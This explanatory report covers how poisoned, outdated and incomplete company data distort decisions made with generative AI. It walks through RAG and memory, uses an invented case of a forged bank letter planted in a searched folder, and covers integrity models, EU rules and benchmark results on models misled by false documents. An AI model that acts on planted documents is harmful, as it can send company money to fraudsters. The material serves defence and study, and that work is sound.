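# Poisoned and incomplete data as a risk to decisions made with generative AI in companies

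## How does company data reach a decision made with generative AI?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other content resembling the material its developers trained it on. Most companies use it in the form of a large language model, which writes text piece by piece by predicting which words are likely to come next. They use these models to compare suppliers, answer staff questions about policy and find faults in machines. Increasingly, they also use agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as sending a payment or changing a record.

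The software's recommendations depend on the data it works from. If the data are tampered with, out of date, or missing the deciding fact, the software can give a well-written but wrong answer. A company that acts on that answer may pick an unsafe supplier or pay a thief.

In an invented example, a company that makes pumps buys its metal housings from outside foundries. Its purchasing team has an assistant, based on a large language model, that can search company documents. A buyer asks it whether to approve a foundry called Tarn Castings and which bank account should receive the deposit. Company policy allows approval if the foundry has passed a quality audit in the past two years and has no serious defect outstanding. The assistant answers that Tarn passed its audit last autumn, that the buyer can approve it, and that the deposit should go to the account ending in 4471. The whole answer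 is correct this time, and the buyer approves Tarn and forwards the account number to the finance department.

### Where the assistant gets its information

The answer can draw on four sources. The first is pretraining, the earliest and largest round of training. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes it as the stage in which a model learns general patterns from vast amounts of unlabelled data, much of which developers scrape from public websites. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to make the best use of the computing power. Pretraining gives the assistant its English and its general notion of what an audit or a deposit is. It may also provide some information about Tarn, if Tarn appeared on web pages before the developer stopped collecting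 text. It provides nothing from after that date, and normally nothing from the pump maker's private files.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. The model's developer does some of it, using examples of good answers and human judgements of which answers are better, and a company can then do more. The pump maker might fine-tune the model on three thousand past purchasing decisions, so that recommendations follow the company's format and give delivery times the weight its buyers give them. The model can also learn the buyers' bad habits from those decisions. If they used to approve any foundry from a certain region with little scrutiny, the assistant will probably favour those foundries too.

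Both kinds of training spread what the model learns across its parameters, which are billions of numbers, so nobody can correct a fact there as they would correct a cell in a spreadsheet. This is one reason companies use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up documents in a knowledge base when a question arrives and gives them to the model with the question. NIST notes that RAG lets a company change the information available to a model without retraining it. Tarn's account number isn't on any public website, so it almost certainly reaches the assistant through RAG.

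The last source is memory, which consists of notes the software keeps between sessions. Microsoft turns it on by default in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its workplace assistant. Copilot's memory holds memories the user has saved, details Copilot infers from past chats, and the user's standing instructions. These are stored in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox. According to Microsoft, Copilot uses the saved memories as part of the context for later answers. Suppose the buyer mentioned in March that Tarn was the team's usual foundry. In October, that remark may still be in memory and push the answer towards approval, although the buyer has forgotten making it.

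Context means everything the model reads when it answers: the question, the operator's instructions, the retrieved passages and any stored memories. A company can inspect and edit most of the context, but it has far less control over the model's parameters, especially when it rents the model from someone else.

### How retrieval works, step by step

In RAG, a program cuts each document into passages, called chunks, before anyone asks a question. *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion* (2026), an account of an industrial deployment, explains that search generally works more reliably on short, coherent passages than on whole articles, especially when the articles are long or cover several subjects. *Structure and Diversity Aware Context Bubble Construction for Enterprise Retrieval Augmented Systems* (2026) describes a system in which a passage can be one row of a spreadsheet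 or one paragraph of a PDF, labeled with its file and its sheet or section. In that system, Tarn's row in the supplier list would be a separate passage, as would each paragraph of the purchasing policy.

Splitting a document into smaller passages isolates each point more precisely, while larger passages make for a smaller index but can blur the details. *On Accelerating Grounded Code Development for Research* (2026) gives the example of a scientific paper of 7,000 to 15,000 tokens, which might yield 10 to 30 passages of 500 to 1,000 tokens each. A split at any size can also separate a statement from its exception. For example, one paragraph of an audit report may record that Tarn passed, and the next may add that the pass lapses if Tarn moves its furnace. If a search retrieves only the first paragraph, the assistant receives the result without the condition.

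Next, a second and usually much smaller model, the embedding model, turns every passage into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning. Passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. When the buyer's question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the system looks for the passages nearest to it. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity. For a question vector q and a passage vector p, it is

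cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

where q · p is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |q| and |p| are the lengths of the vectors. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the sum. Put the question at (3, 4), a passage on Tarn's bank details at (4, 3) and the canteen menu at (4, −3). Each vector has length 5. The bank passage scores (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, and the menu scores (12 − 12) / 25 = 0, so the system fetches the bank passage.

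The formula does not measure whether a passage is true. A passage with a false account number for Tarn is as much about Tarn's bank account as one with the right number, and it can score as well or better.

The system then fetches only the few closest passages. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) tests ways of answering questions from companies' financial filings. Its basic RAG set-up split 5,210 sections of filings into 508,714 passages of 1,400 characters, each overlapping the next by 200. For each question it retrieved the eight closest passages, so lower-ranked ones had no part in the answer, however important they were. Even some of the eight might be left out, because the set-up capped the text sent to the model at 9,000 characters and eight full passages come to 11,200.

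Comparing the question with every vector in a large collection takes too long, so most systems use a faster, approximate search. This search does not always fetch the nearest passages, and *On Accelerating Grounded Code Development for Research* warns that it can miss relevant ones.

In the final step, the software puts the question and the retrieved passages into one prompt, and the model writes its answer from both, as *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) describes. Developers usually add instructions. Those in *Beyond Similarity Search* required the model to answer only from the excerpts, cite a filing for every claim, and never guess at relationships the excerpts did not state. Such rules are useful because they keep the model to its sources, but they do not correct errors in those sources. If a retrieved passage contains a false account number,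 a model that follows the rules will repeat the number and cite its source.

For the buyer's question, the search might return Tarn's row in the supplier list, the policy paragraph on audits, a summary of last autumn's audit and a few emails about delivery dates. The assistant uses these to write a few lines, with wording partly shaped by its pretraining and fine-tuning, and a person then decides. If the pump maker had made the assistant an agent with access to the payment system, it could send the account number from a spreadsheet row to the bank without anyone reading it first.

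### Poisoned, polluted and incomplete data

Data poisoning means deliberately planting or altering data so that an AI system gives wrong or attacker-chosen outputs. In the example, a fraudster gets a letter with Tarn's letterhead, announcing a change of bank, into a shared folder that the assistant searches. The search finds the letter because it closely matches the question, and the assistant tells the buyer to send the payment to the fraudster's account.

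NIST uses the term only for attacks on training data, but many practitioners use it more widely. CSO Online's *Poisoned truth* (2026), a feature for heads of corporate security, also applies it to tampering with RAG systems, internal knowledge bases and the memory of agents. The wider use fits most companies better, because many of them build on existing models and never train one from scratch. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that an attacker who can alter the outside content doesn't need to touch the model or the user's prompt. They also cite experiments in which planted memories affected an agent's answers or actions in later sessions. The fraudster in the example therefore has several options, such as publishing web pages that a developer might collect for pretraining or adding invented approvals to the past decisions that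 the pump maker uses for fine-tuning. Security specialists disagree about how often attackers use any of these methods against companies.

Data pollution is wrong, stale or contradictory data that nobody planted on purpose. Suppose Tarn really did change banks two years ago. Finance corrected its supplier list, but the purchasing team kept an old copy with the closed account, and the knowledge base contains both. The buyer may get either account number, depending on which row scores higher. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO Online that companies feed their models from old shared folders, stale email archives, earlier drafts and conflicting databases, with no clean point of reference among them.

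Gary McGraw, founder of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, told CSO Online that "the difference between pollution and poisoning is simply intent". A wrong account number looks the same in a spreadsheet whether a thief or a clerk typed it, and the assistant treats it the same way. The consequences can differ, however. A payment to Tarn's closed account will probably bounce, whereas a payment to the fraudster's account will go through, because the fraudster chose that number to receive the money. The company also has to respond differently. It can correct a clerk's mistake, but after finding a forged letter it has to investigate who put it there and what else they changed.

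Incomplete data lack a fact the decision depends on. Suppose an inspector found cracks in a batch of Tarn's housings last month, which rules out approval under the policy. The inspector may have mentioned it by telephone and never written it down. There may be a report that ranked ninth in a search that fetches only eight passages. Or the quality department may keep its reports in a folder that the assistant has no permission to open. In each case the assistant may well recommend approval, and its recommendation can consist entirely of true statements, such as that Tarn passed an audit last autumn.

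A gap in the data can be as small as a missing date. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and American, Australian, British and New Zealand partners, warns that missing metadata can leave data incomplete or inaccurate. Metadata is the information about where data came from and what they are for. If the purchasing team's old supplier list had carried a date, a careful reader could have seen that it was two years out of date.

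The categories overlap, because poisoning differs from pollution by intent, while data are incomplete whenever something is missing, deliberately or not. Anand (2026) points out in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* that an attacker can delete part of a dataset as well as add invented records. For example, someone at Tarn with access to the quality folder could delete the report on the cracks, which would leave the pump maker's data both poisoned and incomplete.

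### Why these failures are hard to notice

Bad data sets off no alarm, CSO Online observes, and the workflow finishes normally. Most other computer problems, such as ransomware or a server crash, are obvious. An AI assistant presents a forged account number in the same tone as a genuine one. Encryption and access controls can protect records from theft, but they don't ensure that the records are correct.

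Bad data is also hard to spot in large collections. Anand notes that a few hundred bad files easily escape detection because training data is so large and mixed. A company's own knowledge base is smaller, but nobody is going to read all of its hundreds of thousands of passages.

Copilot links to its sources, but a buyer who checks them may still miss poisoned or incomplete data. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Explains the Differences Between Copilot Memories* (2025), a post on a practitioners' blog, warns that inaccurate or obsolete company information could affect Copilot's advice, and doubts that people check every citation. The link under the account number opens the forged letter, where the number matches the one in the answer. The first sign of trouble might be a call from Tarn some weeks later, asking what has happened to its deposit. The buyer has no link to open for the missing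 inspection report.

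## How does keeping data correct differ from keeping data protected?

Security specialists usually divide their work into three aims: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read the data, and availability means that they can reach it when they need it. Integrity, in the narrow sense, means that nobody changes data without permission. *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity*, by the security writers Schneier and Ottenheimer, uses a broader sense that also includes accuracy, completeness and quality.

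Nobody tampered with the old supplier list kept by the pump maker's purchasing team, so it has integrity in the narrow sense. But it is incorrect, because it gives a bank account that Tarn closed two years ago.

"Data protection" also has two meanings. To an IT department, it means guarding data against theft, misuse and loss, mostly with encryption, access rights and backups. In European law, it also means the rules on personal data. If a manager asks whether the supplier data are protected, IT and the privacy officer may both say yes without having checked Tarn's account number. IT may say so because it encrypts the data and backs them up, and the privacy officer because the data contain hardly any personal details.

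### What the usual controls guarantee

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. The NSA guidance recommends it for AI data in storage, in transit and during processing. A thief who copies an encrypted supplier list without the key can't read it. But if the list contains a wrong account number, encryption leaves the error in place, and the AI assistant receives the wrong number after decryption.

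Access control sets who may read, change or delete a file. It helps keep data correct because limiting who can edit the supplier list also limits who can introduce errors or false entries. It can't stop mistakes by people who have permission, such as a clerk who mistypes Tarn's account number. A forged letter can also arrive by an authorised route, for example if the purchasing mailbox automatically saves suppliers' attachments to a shared folder. Access rights can also hide a document that the assistant needs.

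Leak-prevention software looks for sensitive data leaving the company, such as a customer list attached to a private email, whereas bad data comes in. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a lecture on access control, points out that a program can't leak a secret without reading it, but can introduce unreliable information without reading any. The fraudster only needs to get one letter into the folder and doesn't have to see any confidential files.

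A backup is a copy of the data from an earlier time. It protects the company against ransomware, broken disks and accidental deletion. But if an account number was wrong when the backup was made, it will still be wrong after the data is restored. A backup may therefore bring back poisoned data.

Checksums come closest to a test of correctness, and people easily read too much into them. A checksum is a short code that a program calculates from a file. With the strongest kind, a cryptographic hash, changing even one character gives a different code, and finding two files with the same code is practically impossible. Suppose finance stores the hash of Tarn's record in March and an auditor calculates it again in October. If H is the hash function and the two codes match, then

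H(record in October) = H(record in March), so record in October = record in March.

The auditor now knows that the record hasn't changed. To know that it is right, the auditor would also need to show that

record in October = Tarn's real account number in October,

and no calculation on the file can show that. If the clerk mistyped the number in February, the check confirms that the mistake is still there. If the number was right in March but Tarn changed banks in June, the check passes as well.

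International bank account numbers contain two check digits that a bank's software can recalculate from the rest of the number, which lets it catch most typing errors. The fraudster's account number still passes this check because it is a valid number for a real account, even though the account doesn't belong to Tarn.

A digital signature adds the signer's identity to the check. The NSA guidance recommends that organisations sign the original data, and that whoever makes a later change sign the new version. This makes it much easier to find out who entered a wrong number, but a clerk can still sign a mistake in good faith. The guidance gives the same warning about content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits. They help a reader judge whether the file is authentic, but can't by themselves show that its content is true.

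Protecting data can make it less correct. One privacy technique in the guidance is masking, which replaces sensitive details with realistic but invented ones. This lets developers test software without exposing real customers. But if someone connects the assistant to a masked copy of the supplier list by mistake, it will give the buyer a plausible but false account number. Another technique, differential privacy, adds random noise to protect individuals, which according to the guidance has to be traded off against accuracy.

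### Biba's rule

Kenneth Biba developed one of the two classic integrity models at MITRE, a US research organisation, as part of an Air Force project to build a secure shared computer. His report, *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), observes that computer security had until then dealt with who may see information. His example is a database of interstate transport routes. Many ordinary programs need to read it, so it can't be secret. But military logistics would depend on it in a national emergency, so hardly anyone should be able to change it. A single security level can't both allow wide access for reading and tightly restrict changes.

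Tarn prints its account number on every invoice, so the number is hardly confidential, but a wrong digit could cost the pump maker its deposit. A company that ranks its data only by sensitivity will put this number near the bottom and give it little protection.

Biba's solution was a second set of levels for integrity, which reflect how much damage an improper change could do. Every file gets a level, and so does every program. Under the version he called strict integrity, a program may read a file only if

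level of program ≤ level of file,

and may change a file only if

level of file ≤ level of program.

A third rule stops a program from calling on another program with a higher level. Together, the reading and writing rules mean that information can't pass from a less trusted file to a more trusted one, however many programs handle it. Suppose a program reads file A and writes to file B, and a second program reads B and writes to file C. B's level can't be higher than A's, and C's can't be higher than B's, so C's can't be higher than A's. The MITRE report describes this as the counterpart of the military secrecy rule, which stops secrets from flowing down to people without clearance.

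A language model that reads untrusted text and writes trusted advice breaks the rule. If finance's payment instructions are at level 3 and the shared folder of incoming letters is at level 1, an assistant at level 3 could write payment instructions but could not read the folder. An assistant at level 1 could read everything, but nothing it wrote could go into a payment instruction. Companies want an assistant that can read the letters and help with payments, so they let it search the folder and let finance act on its answers. The forged letter, at level 1, can then affect where finance sends money.

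Adding a person to the process doesn't fix this if the person only copies the account number across. It helps if the buyer calls Tarn on a phone number the company already had, because the account number then comes from a better source than the letter.

Biba also described looser rules, each of which is hard to apply to language models. His ring policy lets a program read anything, provided it checks what it reads. This can work for payroll software, which can reject a salary with letters in it and whose code a specialist can inspect. It is much harder for a language model. Bruce Schneier argues in his 2025 essay *The Age of Integrity* that AI models can't distinguish legitimate data from malicious input, or even from malicious commands. Models have since become better at resisting some of these attacks, but nobody can verify a model in the way Biba's policy requires.

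Under another of Biba's rules, the low-water mark, a program's level drops to that of the least trusted file it has read. An assistant that started at level 3 and read a level 1 email would fall to level 1 and could no longer write payment instructions. Biba conceded that this was awkward, since the only way to recover was to restart the program. For an assistant, that would mean starting a new conversation with no stored memories from the old one.

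He also sketched a version that keeps a record but blocks nothing. Each file carries a label showing the lowest level of information that could have influenced it. This may be the most practical idea in the report for a company with a RAG system. An answer based on finance's list and the forged letter would reach the buyer with a level 1 label, even if most of the sources were at level 3. But if the assistant reads a few emails for nearly every question, nearly every answer will get the low label, and buyers will stop looking at it.

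These rules don't cover honest mistakes. A clerk with level 3 rights who types a wrong number into a level 3 list breaks none of them. Biba assumed that someone had already checked the system and found it sound, and he wanted to stop attackers from corrupting it afterwards. He compared integrity in computers to integrity in people, who can stick to a standard whether or not it is any good.

### Clark and Wilson's approach

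David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney published the other classic model in 1987, drawing on how businesses keep their books. The University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* explains that they started by treating a company's data as a model of some part of the company. People can therefore check the data against the real thing, for example by counting the stock in a warehouse or the money, whereas Biba's levels include no such check.

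The model has two main principles. The first is the well-formed transaction, which means that staff can change important records only through approved procedures that keep the records consistent and log every change. At the pump maker, nobody could type a new account number straight into Tarn's row. The procedure might require a written request and a call to Tarn on the phone number already on file, and keep the old account number in the log.

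The second is separation of duties. In Clark and Wilson's example of a purchase, one person authorises the order, another records the arrival of the goods, a third records the invoice, and a fourth authorises payment. A dishonest employee can't invent a purchase alone, because the other records won't match. The arrangement catches honest errors for the same reason. It fails if the employees conspire, or if they approve one another's work without looking.

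The model also requires a procedure to either turn information from outside, such as a newly completed form, into a valid record or reject it. Many RAG systems have no equivalent rule. A program splits the forged letter into passages and adds them to the index alongside the audit reports, without anyone deciding whether the letter belongs there.

AI systems can also weaken the separation of duties. If an agent updates Tarn's bank details and then approves the deposit, one piece of software has done two jobs that the company deliberately gave to different people. The same thing can happen less visibly when a buyer and a finance manager each ask the same assistant before approving, because the company sees two approvals that may both rest on one letter.

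Clark and Wilson's model suits facts that someone can check. Finance can confirm an account number with Tarn, and the quality department can inspect a housing for cracks. The model helps less with a sentence such as "Tarn is a dependable partner", because no one can count or measure dependability. Company documents are full of such sentences.

### Was integrity part of security all along?

Schneier argues that integrity deserves far more attention now that companies use data both to train AI and to run it. He uses the word broadly to mean keeping data accurate from collection to deletion, and he counts familiar features such as the undo button as integrity measures. Inaccurate data, such as the old supplier list, are a breach by his standard even if nobody manipulated them, just as a website that exposes personal data has a privacy breach even if no one looked.

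Schneier has a business interest in the subject. Inrupt, which sells technology for managing personal data, identifies him in *Data Integrity* (2025) as its chief of security architecture and Ottenheimer as a vice president. This is no reason to dismiss the argument, which anyone can check against the examples. Schneier also admits that much work remains, and his open questions include how to measure integrity and how to recover from a breach.

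Integrity is a long-established concern in computer security, and introductory courses teach it as one of the field's three aims. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* lists it with secrecy, availability and accountability as the main headings of security policy. Biba wrote about it in 1977. Ten years later, Clark and Wilson's paper prompted a three-day meeting of specialists, recorded in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

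The objection is right about the theory, but in practice the usual controls stop unauthorised changes and not errors in authorised ones. Biba noticed something similar in his own day, when Defense Department policy already required controls for data integrity but people had mostly interpreted it as a requirement to keep secrets.

Official advice on AI data still leans the same way. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), announced joint guidance on 22 May 2025. The guidance is for defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It was issued as version 1.0 and has no legal force.

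The NSA and its partners set out ten general practices for securing AI data, but only the first directly addresses whether the data were correct to begin with. It is to use reliable, accurate sources and record where data came from. The second and third are to use hashes and digital signatures, which detect changes. Most of the others cover trusted computing environments, access rights, encryption, secure storage, privacy techniques and secure deletion, and the last is regular risk assessment.

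Later parts of the guide cover correctness more fully. They advise organisations to check datasets for inaccurate material before taking them in, fill in missing metadata, remove duplicates and watch for drift, a gradual change in the data a system receives. One example in the guide is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres. But most of this advice is for people who train models, and the pump maker only gives documents to a model that someone else trained.

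According to the guide's rule of thumb, slow changes in a system's performance suggest drift, while sudden, dramatic ones suggest an attack. This may work for a system that makes thousands of similar predictions a day, but it wouldn't catch the forged letter, which changes the answer to only one question about one supplier.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, treats accuracy and security as separate duties. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and organisations must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. Article 5(1)(f) requires security against unauthorised use and accidental loss or damage. Confusingly, the GDPR's label for the security duty is "integrity and confidentiality", which uses "integrity" in the narrow sense of protection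 rather than accuracy.

The GDPR also defines a personal data breach more narrowly than Schneier does, since the breach has to start with a breach of security. If the pump maker's records give the wrong qualifications for an employee because nobody updated them, the company may have broken the accuracy rule, but it hasn't had a data breach.

The GDPR has limited reach over supplier decisions because it covers only information about people. It doesn't cover Tarn's account number if Tarn is a limited company, but it probably would if Tarn were one person trading under their own name.

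The EU AI Act makes a similar division for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 10* covers the data used to train, validate and test these systems. The data must be suitable and representative enough for the system's purpose, and developers must check for gaps and make the data as complete and error-free as they can. The European Commission's *Article 15* covers the finished system, which must be suitably accurate and as resilient as possible to errors. It must also resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its behaviour, with measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

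Neither article covers much about the documents that a RAG system retrieves. Article 10 is about the data that developers use to build and test a system, and Article 15 mentions poisoning of training data and of pre-trained components. Article 15 also mentions inputs designed to make a model err, which could include a planted letter but not an old supplier list. Retrieved documents fit better under the European Commission's *Article 26*, which requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to ensure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. It doesn't mention accuracy, and a row with Tarn's closed account is relevant to a question about Tarn's account even though it is out of date.

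| Provision | What it requires | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 5(1)(d) | Accurate and, where necessary, current personal data | Organisations that decide why and how to use the data | May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 5(1)(f) | Secure personal data | The same organisations | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Training, validation and testing data as complete and free of errors as possible | Providers of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |
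| AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against poisoning | Providers of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26(4) | Relevant and sufficiently representative input data | Deployers who control the input data | December 2027 or August 2028 |

An amendment to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the first group, which had been due to comply in August 2026. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives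 late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for changing the law.

The rules do not apply to systems already on the market before those dates unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The rules also cover providers based outside the EU who sell there, according to the scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

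The pump maker's purchasing assistant is probably not high-risk, because choosing a foundry isn't one of the listed uses. Similar software would be high-risk if the company used it to rank job applicants. Articles 10 and 15 don't apply directly to AI built into the pumps, because the amendment moved machinery to a different part of the Act and left the requirements to machinery law.

The amendment also shows that the law now treats security and accuracy separately. Some high-risk systems also come under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products. If they meet certain conditions in that law, the AI Act treats them as meeting the cybersecurity requirement of Article 15, but they must still meet the accuracy requirement separately. The EU's Joint Research Centre (2023) warned that some systems using emerging AI technologies might be unable to comply with the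 cybersecurity requirement.

### Who should answer for correctness?

This does not yet settle who at the pump maker gets the blame if the assistant recommends a closed account. The three obvious candidates are the head of security, the department that owns the record, and the business unit that uses the answer.

There is a reasonable case for the head of security. The security team controls access to the knowledge base, can see activity across departments and knows how to investigate an attack. It also has to be involved early in case a wrong number turns out to be fraud. But security staff don't know whether Tarn changed banks or whether last month's housings had cracks. If they had to vouch for every supplier record, they would either approve records they didn't understand or delay purchasing for weeks.

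The purchasing team has the strongest practical interest, since it suffers if the housings fail. But it also wants quick approvals, and it kept the old supplier list. Relying on it alone would go against separation of duties, because the people who want the deal would also be checking the facts behind it.

The data owner is best placed to keep the facts correct. Finance can confirm Tarn's bank details, and the quality department can say what its inspector found. The quality department should also be responsible for any report its inspector failed to write, because no one else can notice that it's missing. But finance may keep a perfect list without knowing that the assistant also searches a copy from two years ago.

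The company therefore has to split the responsibility and name a person for each part. Data owners should be responsible for whether their records are correct and current. The head of security should be responsible for who can change those records and whether the company can trace a change. Whoever runs the assistant, which may be IT or the purchasing team, should be responsible for which documents it searches. The buyer is still responsible for the decision, and should check the account number with Tarn before paying a large deposit.

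The old supplier list is the hardest case because it has no owner. Finance didn't make the copy, and the person in purchasing who did may have left. The company could require every document in the knowledge base to have a named owner and remove those that nobody claims. This would also remove some useful documents, leaving the assistant with less to work from.

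## What happens when company records are wrong, out of date or contradictory?

Suppose a search for Tarn's bank details returns the purchasing team's old supplier list, which has a closed account number, instead of finance's list. The model learned nothing about Tarn's account in training, so it has nothing to check the number against, and the assistant will almost certainly repeat it to the buyer.

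The outcome is less certain when the model has learned something about the subject in training. Suppose a foundry's data sheet gives the melting point of grey cast iron as 115°C because someone left out a digit. The real figure is around 1,150°C, which probably appeared many times in the model's training data. The model may give the right figure or copy the wrong one from the data sheet.

### When a document disagrees with training

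No programmer wrote a rule for these cases. Models pick up a tendency during training, and it varies. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models sometimes kept to what they had learned and sometimes followed the retrieved text if it was coherent. A partial explanation, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), is that models rely on training for well-known facts and on documents when they are less confident. The paper estimates how strongly each source supports an answer by running the model with the documents and again without them. The result then depends on

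margin = support from the documents − support from training.

If the margin is positive, the answer follows the documents. For the melting point, both kinds of support are high, and the margin could be positive or negative. For Tarn's account number, training gives almost no support to any answer, so the document determines the answer whether it is right or wrong.

Companies need an AI assistant to follow the documents it retrieves over what the model learned in training, because a policy may have changed last week and the training data may be two years old. But the same tendency makes the assistant follow a ten-year-old policy if the search returns one.

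### How much harm false documents do

Yang, Ma and Du (2026), who work at Amazon, measured both the benefit and the harm in *RAGSTRESS*. They started from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They had Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, turn each of 14,042 questions into a short reference article that gave the answer. Haiku then wrote twelve damaged versions of each article, with four kinds of damage at three strengths. Including the originals, this made 182,546 documents.

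A false article named a wrong option as the correct one, in the same authoritative tone. A contradictory article kept the right answer but added a statement that a different one was correct. Of the other two kinds, one had a mistyped number and the other had a few sentences of off-topic text.

The researchers put 700 of the questions to five models under 15 conditions, which gave 52,500 answers. The models worked with no documents, with clean documents, with the whole collection mixed together, and with each of the twelve kinds of damaged article separately. The search fetched five documents each time, and the prompt didn't warn the models about errors. In each of the twelve damaged conditions, the search could fetch only that kind of article, so the models had no clean copy for comparison. The table shows the percentage of right answers, averaged over the three strengths.

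| Model | No documents | Clean | False | Contradictory | Mistyped numbers | Off-topic text | All mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 74.7 | 89.2 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 95.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 52.2 | 51.0 | 92.2 | 98.2 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 50.4 | 65.0 | 95.2 | 98.9 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 29.9 | 42.1 | 92.5 | 99.0 | 81.6 |
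| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 27.2 | 31.7 | 88.6 | 94.0 | 74.7 |

Llama, the smallest model, scored 42% without documents, 99% with clean ones and 27% with false ones, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. All five models scored at least 98.6% with clean documents, so a company that tested them only on clean records would see little difference between them and might reasonably buy the cheapest.

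A model's score without documents is a poor guide to how it will cope with false ones. Yang and colleagues compare models by their drop in accuracy:

drop = accuracy with clean documents − accuracy with damaged documents.

With false articles, Opus's score fell by 25.0 points and Qwen's by 70.1, even though Qwen had scored 4.5 points higher than Opus with no documents. Knowing an answer and keeping to it when a document contradicts it seem to be separate abilities, and the second depends on how the developer trained the model to use its context. The researchers cite earlier work in which fine-tuning a model to follow instructions changed how it relied on context.

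Opus's 75% accuracy with false articles is less reassuring for a company than it looks. Opus scored 79% without documents, which suggests that it mostly resisted false articles on questions it could already answer. It answered the other 21% correctly when given correct articles, but presumably got most of them wrong when the articles were false. Tarn's account number is like the questions in that 21%, because no model could know it without documents.

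Sonnet, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek did worst with moderate contradictions. Sonnet scored 41% with these and 56% with both subtle and obvious ones, while Opus stayed between 88% and 90% throughout. One likely reason is that Haiku, which wrote the contradictions, hedged the subtle ones, making them weak evidence, and stated the obvious ones without qualification. *Task Matters* (2025) found that the less plausible a passage is, the more likely a model is to keep to what it learned in training. A moderate contradiction may be firm enough to count against the right answer without looking absurd. RAGStress didn't test this explanation, and no person checked that the contradictions Haiku wrote as moderate really were, so the dip may partly come from the way Haiku wrote them.

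### Weaknesses in the experiment

The results for off-topic text show that models can ignore some clutter, but they don't show that missing information is harmless, because the articles still contained the answers. In one part of the paper, the researchers say they replaced the content of these articles with uninformative filler. But the appendix shows that Haiku added two or three sentences to each article and left the correct answer in place. The standard article also gives the letter of the right option. Llama scored about 96% with subtle and moderate filler, against 42% with no documents, which would have been very unlikely if the answers had been removed.

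The figures for mistyped numbers have a similar problem, because those articles also kept the correct letter. A model could choose option C even if the number beside it was missing a digit. If a clerk types Tarn's account number as 4417 instead of 4471, the buyer has no letter to identify the correct number.

In the mixed collection, about 79% of the documents that the search retrieved were damaged, and the models still answered 75% to 95% of the questions correctly. But half of the twelve damaged versions had only mistyped numbers or filler and still gave the letter of the right answer, so the result doesn't show that a company's assistant would do as well if most of its records were false.

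The multiple-choice format matters less than it might seem, because scores also fell when *MIRAGE* (2026) tested longer written answers. On one dataset, GPT-5-mini scored 82 with clean passages and 37 with polluted ones. It is less clear how well Haiku's errors represent those of real clerks. They all come from one model, which belongs to the same Claude family as two of the five models tested. Newer models are now available and may do better. Yang and colleagues offer the benchmark as a way to compare systems, not as a forecast of how often a company's assistant will fail.

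### Documents that used to be right

Most old company documents were true when they were written. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 real cases from medicine, law, software and online platform policies in which the accepted answer had changed. Despite the paper's title, nobody planted the outdated documents. One legal example is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end a 40-year-old doctrine that courts should defer to federal agencies.

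The researchers first asked each model the questions without any documents and kept only those it answered correctly. They then added one outdated statement and asked again. Llama 3.1 8B now got 30% of the medical questions wrong, and Qwen2.5-7B got 37% wrong. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. The common instruction to answer only from the sources probably has a similar effect. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, gave wrong answers after a single outdated statement to 74 of the 83 medical questions it had first answered correctly, but to only 12 of 46 legal questions.

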